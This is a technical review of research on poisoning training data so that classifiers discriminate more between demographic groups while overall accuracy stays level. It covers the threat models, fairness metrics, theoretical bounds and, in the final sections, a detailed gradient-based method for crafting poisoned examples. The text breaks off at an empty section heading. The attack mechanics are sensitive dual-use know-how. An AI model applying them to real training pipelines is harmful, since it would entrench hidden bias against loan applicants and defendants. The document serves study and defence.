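# Data poisoning that makes models less fair while their accuracy holds: the experimental evidence

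## Loss minimisation, poisoned training data and measures of group disparity

Data poisoning means adding, altering or relabelling some of a machine-learning model's training examples in order to change the resulting model. Most of the early attacks aimed to make a model wrong more often. Since 2020 a smaller body of work has examined poisoning that makes a model treat demographic groups more unequally, for example by approving men's loan applications more readily than women's or rating Black defendants as riskier than white ones. Such an attack can widen the gap between groups while leaving overall accuracy roughly unchanged, in which case a developer who checks only accuracy may notice nothing, as Chan and Tong point out in *Adversarial Bias* (2025). How often attacks achieve this depends on how models learn from data and on which gap one measures.

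### How training examples move the boundary

A bank may want to predict from past loans whether a new applicant will repay. Each past loan is a training example with features x (income, existing debt, years in the current job) and a label y, which is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if the borrower defaulted. Logistic regression, a standard method for such tasks, multiplies the features by weights w and adds up the results and a constant b to get a score, z = w·x + b. It then turns the score into a probability of repayment, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the bank approves anyone with p of at least one half, it approves anyone with z ≥ 0. The points where z = 0 form the decision boundary, which with two features is a straight line separating approvals from refusals.

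Training is the search for good values of w and b. A loss function scores how badly the predicted probability fits what happened: −ln(p) for a loan that the borrower repaid, −ln(1 − p) for a default. The learner picks the weights with the lowest average loss over the training set. Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, write this as

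θ̂ = argmin over θ of (1/|D|) Σ ℓ(θ; x, y),

where θ stands for the weights, D for the training set and ℓ for the loss on one example. A loss-minimising learner is any method that works this way. The textbook name is empirical risk minimisation.

In logistic regression, the gradient of an example's loss with respect to the weights is (p − y)x, where x is the example's feature vector, y is its label (0 or 1) and p is the predicted probability that the label is 1. For a given x, the gradient grows with the gap between p and y. At the best weights, the gradients of all the examples sum to zero, leaving aside the penalty on large weights that many implementations add. Suppose repayment is labelled 1 and the model gives a borrower who repaid a 0.9 probability of repaying, so that p − y is −0.1. If an attacker relabels the borrower as having defaulted, p − y becomes 0.9, and the loss on that example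 rises from about 0.1 to 2.3. The gradients no longer sum to zero, and retraining shifts the decision boundary until they do.

In logistic regression, the predicted probability p never quite reaches 0 or 1, so every training example has some influence on the fitted model. Under the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, an example far enough on the correct side of the boundary has zero loss and no influence. A mislabelled example far on the wrong side has a strong influence under either loss, which is why relabelling even a few examples can be an effective attack.

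The average loss counts every loan equally, so a group that supplies a tenth of the examples contributes a tenth of the terms, and model weights that fit everyone else may fit that group badly. Chang and colleagues note that this can happen even on clean data, when the features associated with repayment differ between groups. Poisoning can exploit the same averaging. *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (Solans, Biggio and Castillo, 2020) gives a two-feature illustration in which a few injected points tilt the boundary of a logistic classifier slightly, which puts more of the disadvantaged group on the unfavourable side and more of the advantaged group on the favourable side.

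### What the attacker can do, and to what end

An attacker may be able to choose which examples enter the training set, change their labels, or change their features. Van, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning*, built an attack for each of these powers. At a bank, inventing features would mean forging loan applications, which an attacker may be unable to do. Chang and colleagues therefore confined their attacker to selection and labelling. An insider can choose which records to include without adding any false ones, and somebody who influences decisions on individual cases also influences the labels that a later model will learn from.

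*Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) considers the other extreme, an adversary who can overwrite whole examples, including group membership. Some damage of this kind can occur without an attacker. Solans and colleagues mention annotators who systematically mislabel pictures of people with a certain skin colour.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the training data, the features and the learning algorithm, and can work out how each poisoned example will change the model. A black-box attacker has only partial knowledge. In the version Solans and colleagues study, the attacker has only other data from the same source, trains a surrogate model on it, designs the poison against the surrogate, and hopes that the poison also works on the real model.

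In the general formulation, the attacker chooses the poison to maximise a quantity L_adv(θ̂), where θ̂ is the model learned from the clean and poisoned data together. The attacker's aim determines L_adv. In an accuracy-targeted attack, L_adv is the ordinary loss on new data, regardless of the effect on groups. In a fairness-targeted attack, it is a gap between groups or a smoother function that rises with the gap. An attacker can also mix the two. Some attacks do not solve this problem explicitly and instead follow a rule of thumb about where to put the poison. These names are easy to confuse with older ones, because security researchers call accuracy-targeted attacks "indiscriminate" or "untargeted" and usually keep "targeted" for attacks on particular test cases or small subpopulations.

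Two conventions exist for the amount of poison. The poisoning ratio ε is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. The corruption rate α is the attacker's share of the whole training set. The conversions are

α = ε/(1 + ε) and ε = α/(1 − α).

With 1,000 clean loans, ε = 0.1 means adding 100 poisoned ones, so α is 100/1,100, or about 0.09. At ε = 0.2, α is about 0.17. At ε = 1, the setting in Chan and Tong's main table of results, the attacker adds 1,000 poisoned loans and α = 0.5, so half the training data is poisoned. The difference between ε and α is negligible for small attacks but becomes large as ε grows.

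Konstantinov and Lampert keep α strictly below 0.5, so an attack at ε = 1, which corresponds to α = 0.5, falls just outside their range. Their adversary also replaces examples, whereas most of the experimental attacks add them. If α = 0.1 and the training set holds 1,000 loans, their adversary overwrites about 100 and leaves about 900 genuine ones. An attacker who adds poison up to the same share keeps all 1,000 genuine loans and adds 111 poisoned ones.

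### Measuring the gap between groups

Suppose a model has decided on 200 applicants, and that it is known who would in fact repay. The figures are invented.

| | Group A (advantaged) | Group B (disadvantaged) |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 50 |
| Would repay, and approved | 54 | 40 |
| Would default | 40 | 50 |
| Would default, but approved | 16 | 5 |
| Approved in total | 70 | 45 |

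The true positive rate is the share of good borrowers whom the model approves, which is 0.90 in group A and 0.80 in group B. The false positive rate is the share of bad borrowers whom it approves, which is 0.40 in group A and 0.10 in group B. Ŷ = 1 means that the model approves the borrower, and Y = 1 means that the borrower would repay. The three main measures are as follows.

Statistical parity difference, the gap in approval rates:
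|P(Ŷ=1 | A) − P(Ŷ=1 | B)| = |0.70 − 0.45| = 0.25

Equal opportunity difference, the gap in true positive rates:
|P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A) − P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, B)| = |0.90 − 0.80| = 0.10

Equalised odds difference, the larger of the gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate:
max(|0.90 − 0.80|, |0.40 − 0.10|) = 0.30

All three measures range from 0 to 1, and a model that approved everyone in A and nobody in B would score 1 on each. Accuracy, which is a separate measure, is 81.5% for this model (163 correct decisions out of 200), and is higher for group B (85%) than for group A (78%). Most of the model's mistakes in group A are approvals of people who will default, which lower its accuracy but benefit the applicants who get the money.

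"EOD" stands for the equal opportunity difference in Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues' *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (2020), but for the equalised odds difference in Chan and Tong. For the predictions in the table, the first is 0.10 and the second is 0.30. The second can never be smaller than the first, so comparing the published "EOD" figures directly tends to make the newer attack look stronger. Chang and colleagues' "fairness gap" is also the equalised odds difference, though they write it in terms of error rates.

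Solans and colleagues report two further variants. Their demographic parity is the statistical parity difference with its sign kept (disadvantaged minus advantaged), so it would be −0.25 here. The sign is useful because an attack that exactly reversed a gap would leave the absolute value unchanged. Their average odds difference is the mean of the gaps in false positive rate and true positive rate, ½(0.30 + 0.10) = 0.20. They describe −1 as its most unfair value, but their printed formula gives positive numbers when the model favours the advantaged group, so either the description or the formula has the wrong sign.

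The disparate impact ratio divides the approval rates instead of subtracting them, so rates of 0.45 and 0.70 give a ratio of about 0.64. Ratios and differences can rank models differently. Approval rates of 0.90 and 0.70 give a difference of 0.20 and a ratio of 0.78, while rates of 0.30 and 0.10 give the same difference and a ratio of 0.33.

Solans and colleagues built their attack around this ratio, partly because it is used in law. Under the four-fifths rule in the US Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The model in the table would fail this test, although the rule covers employee selection, not lending.

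The rule's legal footing has weakened considerably. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines containing the rule adopt an unconstitutional reading of employment discrimination law. The federal personnel agency, OPM, then removed references to the guidelines from its regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces that law, plans to rescind them. In July the National Law Review gave November 2026 as the projected date for final action, and according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* the proposal has since gone to the White House for review. Researchers still commonly use 0.8 as a benchmark.

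### Four datasets

The early experiments reuse the same few public datasets. COMPAS holds records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom a commercial tool of that name scored in 2013 and 2014. The task is to predict whether a person will be rearrested within two years, so the favourable prediction is "no". German Credit has 1,000 credit records, each labelled as good or bad credit. Drug Consumption combines demographic details with personality scores, and the attack studies use it to predict whether a person has ever taken cocaine. Adult comes from the March 1994 US Current Population Survey and covers 48,842 people before cleaning, according to the survey *Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

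In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 500 articles on fairness and found Adult in 118 of them, COMPAS in 81 and German Credit in 35. They doubt that any of these popular datasets is a good general benchmark, citing contrived tasks, noisy data, coding mistakes and their age.

They point out that nobody can reliably recover a person's sex from German Credit. This matters for poisoning research because Mehrabi and colleagues and Chan and Tong both use gender as the group attribute on that dataset, so the gaps they measure there may not be gaps between men and women. The dataset is also small. By Chan and Tong's counts, a test set of 200 people would contain about 64 from the smaller group, about 23 of them with a positive label. Changing one prediction among those 23 would move the group's true positive rate by about four percentage points.

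### The claim and its sources

In 2021 Konstantinov and Lampert summed up the experimental work, citing Solans, Chang, Mehrabi and their colleagues. They wrote that strong poisoning attacks "can negatively impact the fairness of specific learners based on ...". This was background to their own theorems, which concern the harm an adversary can do to any learner. The claim is cautious in that it covers only specific learners and does not mention accuracy.

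A few pages later they make the stronger claim that all three studies show severe damage to *fair* learners, meaning those trained with fairness as a goal. That fits Chang and colleagues, whose main targets were models trained under a fairness constraint, which limits the gap between groups that a model may show on its training data. It fits the other two studies poorly, because Solans and colleagues attacked ordinary classifiers with no such constraint, and Mehrabi and colleagues also set out to make a standard loss-minimising model less fair.

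The three studies also had different aims. Solans and colleagues sought to widen the gap between groups while keeping accuracy close to its original level. Mehrabi and colleagues offered one family of attacks meant to harm fairness with little visible loss of accuracy, and another with an adjustable parameter for harming fairness, accuracy or both. Chang and colleagues sought to lower accuracy, and reported a wider gap between groups on test data as a further consequence. Because their attack was designed to lower accuracy, their results can support the claim that poisoning makes models less fair, but not that it does so with accuracy intact.

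## How accuracy can stay the same while disparity grows

Overall accuracy is an average over people, so each group counts in proportion to its size. With two groups,

accuracy = P(A) × accuracy in A + P(B) × accuracy in B,

where P(A) and P(B) are the groups' shares of the population. A model can be right about someone either by approving a person who would repay or by refusing one who would default, so the average splits further:

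accuracy = Σ over groups g of [P(g, Y=1) × TPR_g + P(g, Y=0) × (1 − FPR_g)].

TPR_g and FPR_g are the true and false positive rates in group g, and P(g, Y=1) is the share of the whole population that is in group g and would repay. For the bank with 200 applicants in the previous section, the sum is 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.815, the same 81.5% as before.

Disparity measures compare one group's rate with another's without weighting by group size, so a group of fifty counts as much as a group of fifty thousand. An attacker can therefore widen a gap with little effect on overall accuracy, either by worsening a rate that contributes little to it (dilution) or by making changes whose effects on accuracy cancel out (compensation).

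### Dilution

Suppose the true positive rate in group B falls by δ and nothing else changes. Accuracy then falls by δ × P(B, Y=1). If group B makes up a tenth of the population and half its members would repay a loan, P(B, Y=1) is 0.05. If the true positive rate falls by 0.2, a fifth of the group's good borrowers are now refused loans, but accuracy falls by only 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, or one percentage point. On a test set of 1,000 people, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a developer could easily attribute the drop to chance.

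In the extreme case, a model refuses all 100 members of group B in a population of 1,000 and decides the other 900 cases correctly. If 50 members of group B were qualified, the model makes 50 mistakes and is 95% accurate. Its equal opportunity difference is 1, because it approves every qualified person outside group B and no one in it.

The harm is easier to notice when the harmed group is large, because overall accuracy falls further. If the two groups are equal in size and half of each would repay, P(B, Y=1) is 0.25, and the same 0.2 fall in group B's true positive rate lowers accuracy by five percentage points. In the German Credit test set described earlier, about 23 of 200 people belong to the smaller group and have a positive label, so accuracy would fall by about 2.3 points.

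Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, measured dilution directly. They tried to ruin a classifier's performance on one chosen subpopulation, a set of similar examples, while leaving it unchanged on everything else. Their black-box attacker could only add training examples. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of objects and animals, 126 poisoned examples produced a 74% error rate on one subpopulation, while accuracy elsewhere stayed similar to the clean model's. On a dataset of faces, 29 poisoned examples raised the error on one subpopulation by 50%.

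These subpopulations need not be demographic groups, so the results show that poisoning can confine its damage to a small part of the data, but they do not measure a gap between, say, men and women. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) also reports that subpopulations of the Adult dataset vary widely in vulnerability, even under stronger attacks. Damage to a small group lowers overall accuracy only slightly, but an attacker may not be able to inflict it.

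### Compensation

Changes in errors can offset each other and leave accuracy unchanged even when neither group is small. For example, a model might classify two groups of 500 people, with half of each group positive, and make 50 false negatives and 50 false positives in each group. Poisoning then changes the errors to 80 false negatives and 20 false positives in the disadvantaged group, and to 20 false negatives and 80 false positives in the advantaged group.

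| | Either group, before | Disadvantaged, after | Advantaged, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives approved | 200 | 170 | 230 |
| Positives refused (false negatives) | 50 | 80 | 20 |
| Negatives approved (false positives) | 50 | 20 | 80 |
| Negatives refused | 200 | 230 | 170 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
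| Selection rate (share approved) | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.62 |

Accuracy stays at exactly 80%, while the statistical parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds differences all rise from 0 to 0.24. The ratio of selection rates falls from 1 to 0.61, well under the four-fifths benchmark. At least 120 of the 1,000 people receive a different decision, with 60 in the disadvantaged group losing an approval and 60 in the advantaged group gaining one.

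Accuracy is also still 80% within each group, so breaking it down by group would not reveal the disparity. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), which is about simulated stand-ins for human respondents, recommends reporting performance on the worst-served group beside the average, because the largest groups dominate the average. That would expose dilution, but exposing compensation requires the two error rates, or the selection rates, for each group.

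Unpoisoned models show similar patterns. *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness in Law Enforcement* (Alsayed, 2026) describes a classifier with an overall accuracy of 75.5%, whose false negative rate ranged from 11% to 50% across age groups and whose false positive rate ranged from 25% to 46%. The ranges are given without group sizes, so the extremes may come from small groups with noisy rates. A better-known case is the COMPAS risk score. According to *Algorithmic Fairness*, the news organisation ProPublica found in 2016 that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk, while white defendants who did reoffend were almost twice as likely as Black ones to have been rated low-risk.

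A group's selection rate equals its base rate (the share of the group that is truly positive) minus its false negatives plus its false positives, each as a share of the group. With base rates of 0.50 and 100 errors per group of 500, the disadvantaged group's rate can fall to 0.30 and the advantaged group's can rise to 0.70, so the gap cannot exceed 0.40 unless accuracy falls. For two groups of equal size with equal base rates, the cap is twice the error rate, so a model with 95% accuracy could reach a gap of only 0.10. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) point out in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that at perfect accuracy the gap equals the difference in base rates, which leaves no room to widen it.

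The exact cancellation in the table is artificial, but real models can come close to it because small shifts of the decision boundary change accuracy very little. If a model's probabilities are right, an applicant with p = 0.5 is as likely to repay as to default, so approving or refusing that person is equally accurate on average. Suppose that 10% of the disadvantaged group have a p between 0.5 and 0.6, averaging 0.55, and that a shift of the boundary turns their approvals into refusals. The model was right about 55% of them and is now right about 45%. The group's accuracy falls by 0.10 × 0.10, or one point, while its selection rate falls by ten. If the model also starts to approve the 10% of the advantaged group with a p between 0.4 and 0.5, the gap in selection rates widens by 0.20 while overall accuracy falls by one point. Halving the width of both bands, and so the number of people in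 them, halves the increase in the gap and reduces the accuracy loss to a quarter of a point.

Researchers have observed in practice that many models can have the same accuracy but disagree about individual people, a situation they call model multiplicity. Laufer and colleagues explain that developers can often build such models, and that some of them select one group much more often than another while others do not. They want to find the less discriminatory models, but an attacker could exploit the same variation to produce a more discriminatory one.

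### What an attacker can force on any learner

The examples so far show that one model can have a much wider gap than another with the same accuracy. Konstantinov and Lampert proved that, for some problems, an attacker can also push a learner from the fairer model to the less fair one. In their setting, each training example has probability α of being marked. The attacker knows the true population, the learning method and all the unmarked data, and can overwrite the marked examples with anything. The learner receives only the resulting dataset and must choose one model from a given set.

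Let P0 be the smaller group's share of the population, and let D(h) be the statistical parity difference of model h on clean data. Their Theorem 3 is as follows. For any α below 0.5 and any P0 up to 0.5, there is a finite set of candidate models such that, whatever learning method one uses, some population and some attacker exist for which, with probability at least one half, the learned model h has the lowest error of any candidate and yet

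D(h) − D(h*) ≥ min(α/(2P0), 1),

where h* is another candidate with the same error. With α = 0.02 and P0 = 0.1, the bound is 0.02/0.2 = 0.1. An attacker who controls 2% of the data can add at least 0.1 to the gap without any loss of accuracy. If the smaller group makes up only 2% of the population, the bound is 0.5, and at 1% it reaches its maximum of 1.

The proof sets up two populations, here called world 1 and world 2, that call for different models, and shows how the attacker can make them look identical. At α = 0.02 and P0 = 0.1, in terms of loans, applicants come in four profiles:

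| Profile | Share of applicants | Outcome | Group in world 1 | Group in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.0% | repay | larger | larger |
| 2 | 9.0% | default | smaller | smaller |
| 3 | 1.0% | repay | smaller | larger |
| 4 | 1.0% | repay | larger | smaller |

The learner can choose only between two models, M3 and M4. Both approve profile 1 and refuse profile 2. M3 also approves profile 3 and refuses profile 4, while M4 does the reverse. In either world, each model wrongly refuses about 1% of applicants, so both are about 99% accurate. Neither uses group membership as an input.

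In world 1, M3 is the fairer model. It approves about 10% of the smaller group and 99% of the larger one, a gap of 0.89, while M4 approves nobody in the smaller group and everybody in the larger one, a gap of 1. In world 2, M4 is the fairer model.

The attacker in world 1 replaces half of the marked examples with profile 3 applicants recorded as members of the larger group, and the other half with profile 4 applicants recorded as members of the smaller group. Profiles 3 and 4 now each appear equally often in both groups, and each combination of profile and group makes up 1% of all records. The attacker in world 2 makes the same replacements with the groups swapped and produces exactly the same mixture, so more data cannot help the learner tell the two worlds apart. If the learner picks M4 at least half the time, it fails at least half the time in world 1. Otherwise, it fails more than half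 the time in world 2.

The inserted records have the right outcome for their profile, and only the group membership is false. This attack requires the ability to falsify group membership, although another attack might not.

Theorem 1 in the same paper shows that an attacker can also widen the gap while lowering accuracy. There the outcomes for profiles 3 and 4 also differ between the worlds, so each model is perfect in one world and wrong about both profiles in the other. With probability at least one half, the learned model's error exceeds that of the better candidate by at least min(α/(1 − α), 2P0(1 − P0)), and its gap is wider by at least min(α/(2P0(1 − P0)(1 − α)), 1). For α = 0.02 and P0 = 0.1, that is two points of accuracy and 0.11 of disparity. The proof of Theorem 3 yields the same 0.11, although the theorem states the simpler, slightly lower bound α/(2P0). The attacker in Theorem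 3 therefore gets as much disparity as in Theorem 1 without the two-point loss of accuracy. Konstantinov and Lampert consider this the more troubling case in practice, because an inaccurate model is often easy to detect.

Theorem 4 covers the equal opportunity difference, again with accuracy at its best. Let P10 and P11 be the shares of the population that are positive and belong to the group with fewer and with more positives respectively. The excess gap is then at least

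min(α/(2(1 − α)P10), 1) × (1 − P10/P11).

With α = 0.02, P10 = 0.05 and P11 = 0.45, this comes to 0.18. Again the learner chooses between two models that wrongly refuse about 1% of all applicants. In one model those applicants all come from the larger group, whose true positive rate falls by 0.02, and in the other they all come from the smaller group, whose rate falls by 0.20. The attacker keeps the learner from telling which model is which. This is dilution with accuracy held exactly level. The fairer model is almost fair here, whereas the fairer model in the Theorem 3 example already has a gap of 0.89. The last factor in the formula shrinks to zero when both groups supply equally many positives, though Konstantinov and Lampert believe that this factor comes from their method of proof and not from the problem itself.

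Small groups are also vulnerable because an attacker who puts all the poison into one of them can make it a large part of that group's data, even if it is a small part of the whole dataset. In *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023) showed that poisoning a fraction α of the data can shift a fixed model's apparent selection rate in a group by up to α/((1 − α)r + α), where r is the group's share of the population. At α = 0.02, this is 17 percentage points for a group that makes up a tenth of the population and 4 points for one that makes up half.

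### From existence to real data

Theorems 3 and 4 prove that hard problems exist but do not establish how common they are. The candidate models in each proof are equally accurate by design, so the attacker can easily keep accuracy intact. Ordinary logistic regression on COMPAS or Adult selects from infinitely many models, and whether poisoned data leads it to an unfair one with nearly the same accuracy has to be tested by experiment. The proofs also favour the attacker by choosing the population after fixing the learning method, whereas a bank, for example, faces a single population that nobody chose to make its method fail.

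The result also depends on which models the learner may use. If the learner in the four-profile example could approve everyone, it would have no gap and an accuracy of 91%, compared with 99% for M3 and M4. Konstantinov and Lampert acknowledge that perfect fairness is trivial to achieve whenever the candidates include a constant model like this one, so they had to construct a set without one.

Blum and colleagues let the learner randomise, following an ordinary model most of the time and otherwise predicting by a weighted coin flip. They showed that such a learner loses accuracy only in proportion to α when it must satisfy statistical parity, and in proportion to the square root of α when it must satisfy equal opportunity. But for equalised odds, they found natural populations on which an attacker can still force a large loss of accuracy on any fair learner, even when α is small.

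They present their paper as more optimistic than Konstantinov and Lampert's, which is true for accuracy, but it does not refute Theorem 3. They require their learner to be fair only on the poisoned data. By their own formula, a model with no gap on that data can have a true gap of up to 0.17 when α is 0.02 and the smaller group makes up a tenth of the population. Their guarantee also assumes that at least one of the original candidates is fair, which is not true of M3 and M4.

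Konstantinov and Lampert also proved upper limits on the damage for learners that know α and the group shares and have plenty of data. Like the lower bounds, these limits on disparity rise with α and fall as P0 grows, but their constants are much larger. At α = 0.02 and P0 = 0.1, the limit on the excess statistical parity difference is 3, which is uninformative because this quantity cannot exceed 1. The limit falls below 1 only when α is under about 0.005. The theory therefore doesn't determine where the effect lies between the guaranteed minimum of 0.1 and the possible maximum.

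Some evidence suggests that disparity can change on real data without a loss of performance, as an attacker would need. Laufer and colleagues repeatedly resampled the training set of Adult, trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) on each sample, and kept the model with the smallest gap in selection rates on separate data. The more samples they drew, up to 100, the smaller the gap became on fresh test data, on average, and the model's usefulness did not decline. If chance differences between samples can narrow the gap while performance holds, an insider who chooses the training records could presumably widen it. Their experiment did not test that, and resampling alone may produce only modest changes.

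### When nobody records who belongs to which group

In the compensation example, the bank approves 500 people both before and after the attack, and 100 of them default each time. A bank that doesn't record group membership would therefore see no change in its approval rate, default rate or accuracy. If it did record group membership, it would see that it had approved 38% of one group and 62% of the other. It might also notice that approved borrowers from the disadvantaged group default less often (20 of 190, against 80 of 310), which may suggest that the model applies a stricter standard to that group.

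Konstantinov and Lampert warn that in such conditions a biased model could stay in use for a long time unnoticed. Group data would solve only part of the problem. As Laufer and colleagues explain, a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. It can calculate the gap in selection rates from its decisions and the group labels, but true positive rates also depend on whether refused applicants would have repaid, which the lender never finds out.

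Lenders often lack group data for legal reasons. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act originally restricted collecting such data so that malicious decision-makers could not use it to discriminate, according to *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026). Lenders still look for disparities. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors, and every interviewee at a lender covered by fair lending law described a unit responsible for compliance. These units generally estimate race from surname and address, except for mortgages, where lenders must report data on individual loans.

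*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) showed that such estimates generally cannot determine the true disparity. A lender may still detect a large gap but could miss a moderate one or misjudge its size.

Many lenders also keep group data from the people who build their models, because they fear that using it would count as discrimination. Black and colleagues heard of compliance staff who told developers to change a model but didn't let them see the analysis that had found the problem. So the staff who know the training data best, and would be most likely to spot poisoned records, may be unable to see the gap those records cause.

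Testing also depends on regulators. Interviewees told Black and colleagues that government examinations, far more than lawsuits, were the reason their firms tested at all. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has since removed liability for unintended disparities from its lending rules, although courts have consistently read the underlying statute as prohibiting them.

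## Poisoned examples found by gradient ascent

Konstantinov and Lampert's attacker benefits from a population chosen to make the learner fail. An attacker facing an ordinary classifier and a fixed dataset has to search for harmful examples. Solans and colleagues presented a way to find them at a European machine-learning conference in 2020. Their method starts from a mislabelled training example and changes its features step by step, each time in the direction that makes the retrained model treat the two groups more unequally.

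### One optimisation inside another

The attacker has a training set D_tr and a separate validation set D_val, which contains only clean examples and records each person's group. The attack adds an example with features x_c and label y_c to the training set, keeps the label fixed and adjusts the features. Formally, the attacker solves

maximise over x_c: L_adv(D_val, θ*)

where θ* = argmin over θ of L_train(D_tr ∪ {(x_c, y_c)}, θ)

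and x_min ≤ x_c ≤ x_max.

The first line is the attacker's problem, and the second is the learner's ordinary training. The attacker's problem is harder because every candidate x_c leads to a different trained model θ*. Problems with this nested structure are called bilevel optimisation problems.

The third line keeps each feature within the range found in the training data. Because it limits the features one at a time, the attack can still produce combinations that no real person has. On its own, the limit would also allow fractional counts, such as a defendant with 2.5 juvenile felonies. Solans and colleagues call their attack "only barely constrained" and leave stricter limits, such as a maximum distance from a real record, to future work. Their results therefore apply to attackers who can invent records, and may overstate what attackers who can only select or relabel real ones could do.

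The attacker can place many poisoned examples by inserting them all at the start and then adjusting them in turn. Adding and adjusting them one at a time is faster, but an early example may no longer be well placed once later ones have moved the boundary.

### Turning disparate impact into a smooth loss

The attacker wants to lower the disparate impact ratio, which is the disadvantaged group's selection rate divided by the advantaged group's. This ratio changes only when the model's decision about someone in the validation set changes. A tiny change to one poisoned example usually changes no decisions, so the gradient of the ratio is zero almost everywhere and the attacker can't use it to improve the example.

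Solans and colleagues replace the ratio with a loss:

L_adv = Σ over disadvantaged people of ℓ(x, 1; θ) + λ × Σ over advantaged people of ℓ(x, 0; θ).

Here 1 is the favourable label, 0 is the unfavourable one, and λ is the size of the disadvantaged group divided by the size of the advantaged group, which gives both groups equal weight. The attacker ignores the true labels, assigning 1 to everyone in the disadvantaged group and 0 to everyone in the advantaged group. The attacker then maximises the model's loss on these invented labels, which pushes the model to predict 0 for disadvantaged people and 1 for advantaged people.

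Suppose the model gives a disadvantaged applicant a 0.7 probability of repaying. With the invented label 1, the logistic loss is −ln(0.7), or about 0.36. If poisoning lowers the probability to 0.4, the loss rises to 0.92. For an advantaged applicant with the invented label 0, raising the probability from 0.7 to 0.9 increases the loss from 1.20 to 2.30. Both changes help the attacker, and even a small shift in either probability affects the loss.

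A two-feature example from Solans and colleagues shows how the loss and the ratio vary with the position of a single poisoned point. The loss is highest roughly where the ratio is lowest, so raising the loss lowers the ratio. By the figure's colour scales, the loss varies from about 0.10 to 0.24, but the ratio only from about 0.165 to 0.174. The ratio was already far below the 0.8 benchmark, and one point could hardly change it.

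The loss is an imperfect stand-in because it can rise without any decision changing. For a disadvantaged applicant, the logistic loss changes with the model's score at a rate of 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability of acceptance. That rate is 0.5 for someone on the decision boundary and 0.95 for someone with p = 0.05, whom the model already refuses. The attack therefore gains more from lowering the score of an applicant the model already confidently refuses than from lowering a borderline applicant's score by the same amount.

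The formula also has no term for accuracy. Solans and colleagues say they designed the objective to harm fairness without much effect on accuracy, but it does not use the true labels of the validation examples, so the attacker is free to lower accuracy when that widens the gap. Accuracy can still hold because the learner also has to fit the clean training examples, which outnumber the poisoned ones.

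### Following the gradient through training

The attack computes the direction in which moving x_c raises L_adv fastest, takes a small step that way, and clips any feature that has left its permitted range. It repeats these steps until L_adv barely changes.

The difficulty is that x_c doesn't appear in L_adv directly. With a linear classifier, the poisoned example affects the validation predictions only by changing the trained weights, so the chain rule gives

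∇_x L_adv = (∂θ*/∂x_c)ᵀ ∇_θ L_adv,

where ∇_x is the gradient with respect to the poisoned features. A support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel needs an extra term, because such a model can store the poisoned example and use it directly in its predictions.

The last factor, ∇_θ L_adv, is easy to calculate from the validation set. The other, ∂θ*/∂x_c, is how much the trained weights change when the poison moves. One could estimate it by retraining the model after nudging each feature, but implicit differentiation avoids this. At the best weights, the gradient of the training loss is zero. After the poison moves slightly and the learner retrains, the gradient must be zero again, so the weights must have shifted by just enough to cancel the disturbance. Writing this condition as an equation and solving for the shift gives

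∇_x L_adv = −(∇_x ∇_θ L_train) (∇²_θ L_train)⁻¹ ∇_θ L_adv.

The first factor is how much the training gradient changes when the poisoned examples change. The second is the inverse of the training loss's curvature, which converts that change in the gradient into a change in the weights. When the clean data makes the curvature high, the weights barely move. The third is how much the attacker gains from a change in the weights.

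If the model has a single weight, all three factors are ordinary numbers. Suppose moving the poison by one unit raises the training gradient by 1, and the curvature is 50. The best weight falls by about 1/50, or 0.02. If L_adv, the attacker's objective, rises by 30 for each unit the weight falls, the move raises it by about 0.6.

This calculation also explains why the starting point matters. In logistic regression with one feature and no constant, the first factor is

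(p − y) + z × p(1 − p),

where z is the example's score. Take an example with p = 0.99, so that z is about 4.6. If its label is 1, the model already classifies it correctly and the factor is about 0.04. If the attacker flips the label to 0, the factor is about 1.04, almost 30 times as large. Solans and colleagues warn that an attack starting from a correctly classified example may never get going, since the objective is almost flat there. They recommend picking random examples from the available data and flipping their labels. Even then, gradient ascent may stop at a nearby peak and miss a better one further away.

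Every poisoned example therefore starts as a mislabelled record, which can harm the model even before the attack adjusts its features. Solans and colleagues report no comparison with records whose labels were flipped but whose features were left unchanged, so it is unclear how much of the measured effect comes from the gradient ascent rather than the wrong labels.

### Synthetic data at ten levels of separation

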